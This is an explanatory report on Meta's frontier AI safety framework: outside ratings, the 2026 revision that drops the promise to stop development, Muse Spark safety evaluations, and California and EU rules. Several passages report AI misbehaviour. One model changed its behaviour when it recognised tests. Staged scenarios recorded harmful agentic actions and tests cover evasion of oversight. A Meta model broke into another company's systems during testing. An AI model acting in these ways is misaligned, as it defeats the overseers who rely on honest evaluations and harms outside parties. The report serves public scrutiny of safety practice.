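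The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 grades also help to explain why Meta could beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study and lose heavily elsewhere. The institute's panel gave both companies a D+ for their frameworks, the area of safety in which Meta compared best. Google DeepMind's overall lead, 1.76 to 1.06, came from the other five domains, such as information sharing, where it had a B and Meta a D.

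Differences in scope don't fully explain why the ratings disagreed. By December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel had raised Google DeepMind's grade for its framework to C+ and left Meta's at D+, while SaferAI still put Meta very slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues favoured Meta because its commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release were more explicit, and because Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index's reviewers chose their own weights and graded each domain as a whole, so they could give other things more weight. SaferAI's scores are the better guide to what Meta had committed to do, but a poor guide to how safely it behaved.

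Of the three assessments, only the Index has graded Meta since the company replaced the framework in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June and published the results in July. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, mostly because other companies' scores fell. xAI dropped from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88, so Meta would have come fourth even with its December score of 1.10. Meta's overall grade was again lower than its grade for frameworks. The panel gave Meta a D- for current harms, where one reviewer cited its record on children's safety and a $375 million jury finding. The panel also gave Meta a D+ for governance, partly because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

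The reviewers praised the new framework's "strong threat modeling", for which SaferAI had given the old one its highest mark. They also found familiar faults: some thresholds were still undisclosed, nobody inside or outside Meta was responsible for auditing compliance, and the framework did not give the board power over model releases. One reviewer considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

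The panel thought Meta had weakened its promise to halt development, the commitment on which its 2025 framework had matched Seoul most closely. In the same edition, Meta received its best grade yet for a safety framework. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for weakening this promise, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) made the retreat its main story.

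## What Meta did under the framework and how it replaced it in 2026

In April 2025, two months after publishing the framework, Meta released Scout and Maverick, the first models of its Llama 4 family, with open weights. In their model card, Meta described tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes, but it gave no risk level or scores, so readers could not check how far the models were from a high rating.

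Meta was more open about Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter research model trained to predict what a program does when it runs. In September 2025 it released the weights and published a preparedness report, which described the model's risk tests and the reasons for releasing it. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risks beyond those already in the AI ecosystem. This is plausible for a mid-sized research model, but the conclusion is relative to what other companies had already released, so it has the same weakness as the framework's uplift test.

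Meta did not apply the framework's stricter rules to either release. There is no public case of Meta stopping or withholding a model under the 2025 framework or its replacement. Meta did postpone Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but press reports attributed the delay to disappointing performance.

### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta dated the replacement 7 April 2026 and published it the next day, when it also released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. A change log at the end of the document lists the new instructions for each risk level.

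| Risk level | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with Mitigations |

The rule for high-risk models changed less than it appears to, because both the 2025 and 2026 versions allow Meta to release such a model once it has reduced the risk to moderate.

The 2026 framework drops Meta's explicit promise to stop developing a model if it reached critical risk and mitigation was impossible. In AGORA's copy of the 2025 text, Meta wrote that in such a case "we will stop development and implement" the measures in its table. The 2026 sentence is almost the same but omits the words "stop development and".

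Meta may now continue developing a critical-risk model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Later in the document, Meta says more exactly that it must complete its risk assessments and validate safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows that condition strictly, it still cannot continue developing a critical-risk model until it has adequate safeguards. The 2025 policy also let development resume once safeguards existed. Meta concedes that active development is incompatible with the tight restrictions on access to the weights that this risk level may require.

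The bigger difference is that in 2025 Meta promised to pause first and then look for mitigations, whereas the 2026 framework has no separate pause. If training had continued under the old rule, an employee could have pointed to a clear breach, but under the new one they would have to dispute Meta's judgement that the risk was acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were therefore right that the new promise is weaker, although Meta gave up less than the new label suggests.

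Under the new rule, a model can reach the critical level because it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Yet Meta may deploy that model only after mitigating the risk. These conditions are consistent only if Meta changes the context, for example by offering a filtered online service instead of publishing the weights.

### What became stricter

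Most of the other changes tightened the policy. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor in a given outcome". A model can be a material factor even if a competitor's model would have worked just as well, so this is a much lower threshold than "uniquely enable". The uplift studies may still have the old problem with baselines, because the glossary still lets the control group use existing AI models.

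The critical level now also covers harm that can happen without a release. A model reaches this level if continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for example if someone steals the weights or the model acts on its own inside Meta.

Meta widened its definition of frontier AI too. A model counts if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or the most advanced ones, in any of the framework's risk areas. It also counts if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, or if its training took at least 10^26 computing operations. The amount of computing alone would be a poor guide to a model's abilities, since Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026).

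Meta added loss of control, the largest omission from the 2025 framework, as a third risk area beside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It focuses on losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Meta tests for behaviours such as doing AI research unaided, acting differently when the model recognises a test, and avoiding oversight. It also named nuclear and radiological weapons and AI-controlled machinery as emerging risks, but set no thresholds for them. It argued that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, a problem that a model's expert knowledge does not solve.

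The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now assign risk levels and decide on deployment, replacing an unnamed "leadership team". This makes it clearer who is responsible for a bad decision. But the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and must approve deployments. Alexandr Wang, who holds the post, also leads the AI push that Weiss described in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026), so the person under most pressure to release a model has the final say on whether it is safe. Meta also promised to protect employees who report breaches of the framework in good faith, though it was still developing the procedure.

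The 2026 framework requires a preparedness report for each closed or open frontier release. Meta must give the risk level, test results, safeguards and reasons for deployment and, as far as it safely can, explain what it has left out. Minor modifications are exempt and keep the original model's risk level. Larger updates need a new report, for example those that involve much more computing or make the model materially more capable in one of the risk areas.

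### The first numerical criteria

In 2025 Meta had written that fixed figures were impossible. The new framework has several, some of them only illustrations that Meta may revise.

For cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. The model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves at least 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and does not deploy it before running harder tests. Otherwise, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Breaking into a realistic corporate network, from start to finish, without setting off standard defences would be one high-risk result.

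Reaching 75% is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, and the model may still turn out to be moderate risk. This partly fixes the fault that Stelling and colleagues found in the 2025 text, because an outsider who sees the scores can now tell which tests Meta should have run next.

Meta's example for biology is BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop a weapon. Meta requires a model above moderate risk to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. Meta wrote that it might set higher minimums for more capable models, but 40% under jailbreaks is low for a safeguard meant to reduce high risk to moderate.

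The examples for loss of control are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions in staged scenarios. They apply only once a model has certain abilities, and Meta considers them together with other evidence.

### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Muse Spark was the first model that Meta assessed publicly under these rules. Meta announced the assessment when it released the model on 8 April, but its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, so people were using the model for almost three weeks before outsiders could see the evidence. The framework allows some delay, since it requires a report only "in a timely manner".

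Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and moderate or lower risk with them. It found moderate or lower risk for cybersecurity and loss of control even without safeguards. The safeguards included refusals, systems for detecting persistent misuse, and monitoring of suspicious activity over long periods. Meta kept some details secret to avoid helping people get around the safeguards.

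The high rating was based on two kinds of evidence. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also tested it on the bottlenecks someone would face in making or using a weapon, and it scored 66.7% on chemical threats, 50.0% on biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an operation. An unnamed open-weight model scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0% on the same tests.

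Under the 2025 framework, Meta might have found no significant uplift over that open-weight model and rated Muse Spark moderate risk. It instead rated Muse Spark high risk under the new test and had to show that its safeguards worked. This is the best evidence that the lower trigger made a practical difference.

The table compares Muse Spark with its July successor, Muse Spark 1.1.

| Test | Criterion in the 2026 framework | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
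|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to dangerous biology requests (BioTIER) | At least 80% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | At least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Harmful actions in staged scenarios (Agentic Misalignment) | At most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Hacking challenges solved at the first attempt (Cybench) | None for first attempts | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Multi-stage cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | None | 0.0% | 0.5% |

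Muse Spark easily met the BioTIER criterion. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.2%, but the comparison favors Meta because it tested its own model with all the safeguards of the finished product and its competitors' models through developer interfaces, which leave out any extra protections in their consumer apps.

The 47.7% for harmful actions is less reassuring, because it is just under Meta's limit of 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta published the limit on the day it released the model, so it probably already knew the score. Meeting a limit set after seeing the result is weak evidence of safety, though Meta brought the rate down to 1.1% three months later.

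Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously examined. In Meta's own follow-up, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to release. Such awareness weakens the evidence from tests of good behaviour, since a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

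Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, although Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quoted Zuckerberg promising that the Muse family would include new open-source models. The closed release narrowed the assessment. Meta did not test what attackers could do by retraining the model, because it assumed they had no access to the weights, and it put off a full assessment of novel biological weapons. The rating of moderate or lower is therefore weak evidence of how safe it would be to publish the same weights.

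### From Muse Spark 1.1 to Muse Wonder

In June 2026 Meta reported on a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, this version had the same risk levels as Muse Spark.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. Meta now let outside developers build the model into their own software, connect it to tools and write their own instructions for it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated the same day, still rated chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, and Meta could no longer rule out high risk for cybersecurity. Meta again rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower.

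The model solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges at the first attempt, well above the level at which the framework requires further tests. On multi-stage attacks it succeeded only 0.5% of the time, against 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta could perhaps have used that second result to argue for a moderate rating, so treating the model as high risk was the cautious choice.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September through its coding product and developer service. Five months after Zuckerberg's promise, open weights were still "a future item" (van Weelie, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3*). Meta released Muse Wonder and the larger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, again only through its own services (Meta, 2026, *Muse Wonder*).

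Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from the Muse Wonder models without safeguards, but with them it rated the risk moderate or lower in all three areas (Pogorelec, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, 2026). Meta published a model card at launch and promised a full report with more safety tests "soon", so the public got the model before the full evidence, as with Muse Spark. The delay mattered more this time because the testing company Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks (Forlini, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, 2026).

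### A break-in during testing

In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Under the framework, Meta must promptly update a preparedness report when events materially change its risk assessment. The framework's first example of such an event is a model's involvement in "a major incident".

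A real break-in seems a good candidate, since it is relevant to both cybersecurity and Meta's ability to contain its models. But Meta did not define "major", and the duty applies to models that already have a report. If the model was still unreleased, the incident would belong in its first report, which must include evidence from internal use. The Muse Spark 1.1 report dates from the month before Meta's confirmation, and it is unclear whether Meta has since updated that report or any other.

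### Why Meta and Anthropic changed their promises

Meta presented the new framework purely as an improvement. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called it "significantly updated and more rigorous" and argued that protections had to keep pace with more capable models. The post mentioned the wider list of risks and the new reports, but not that Meta had dropped its promise to stop. Meta disclosed that change in the log but gave no reason, although the framework itself commits Meta to justifying its changes there.

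Anthropic had made a similar change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing openly that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It then separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

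Anthropic's argument against pausing alone leaves room for a pause that every company joins, but Zuckerberg rejected that too. Forlini reported that in October 2026 he again dismissed a coordinated slowdown, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others had called for. She pointed out that such an agreement is only as effective as its weakest member, so Meta's refusal could defeat it even if every other company took part.

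### California's law and the European code

Meta had no obligation under American law to follow its framework until California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Meta also adopted in its definition of frontier AI. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

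The law largely lets the company decide how strict its framework is. Meta must keep its promises, but it can write weaker ones, and the threat of penalties gives it a reason to avoid plain words like "stop". There is no direct evidence that this influenced the 2026 text. The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers, so a break-in during testing that hurt nobody might not count. Meta had welcomed the law as a positive step towards balanced regulation.

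Meta took the opposite position on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, refusing to sign it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, the law it is meant to help companies follow. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still requires Meta to assess and reduce serious risks, so the company has to show regulators in other ways that it complies.

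Besides a framework, signatories of the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a framework might contain, including independent outside assessors and monitoring after release. Meta declined to sign the code, and its 2026 framework has no firm requirement for outside assessors. Its rule on updates, however, uses nearly the same wording as the code. Meta must revise the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined".
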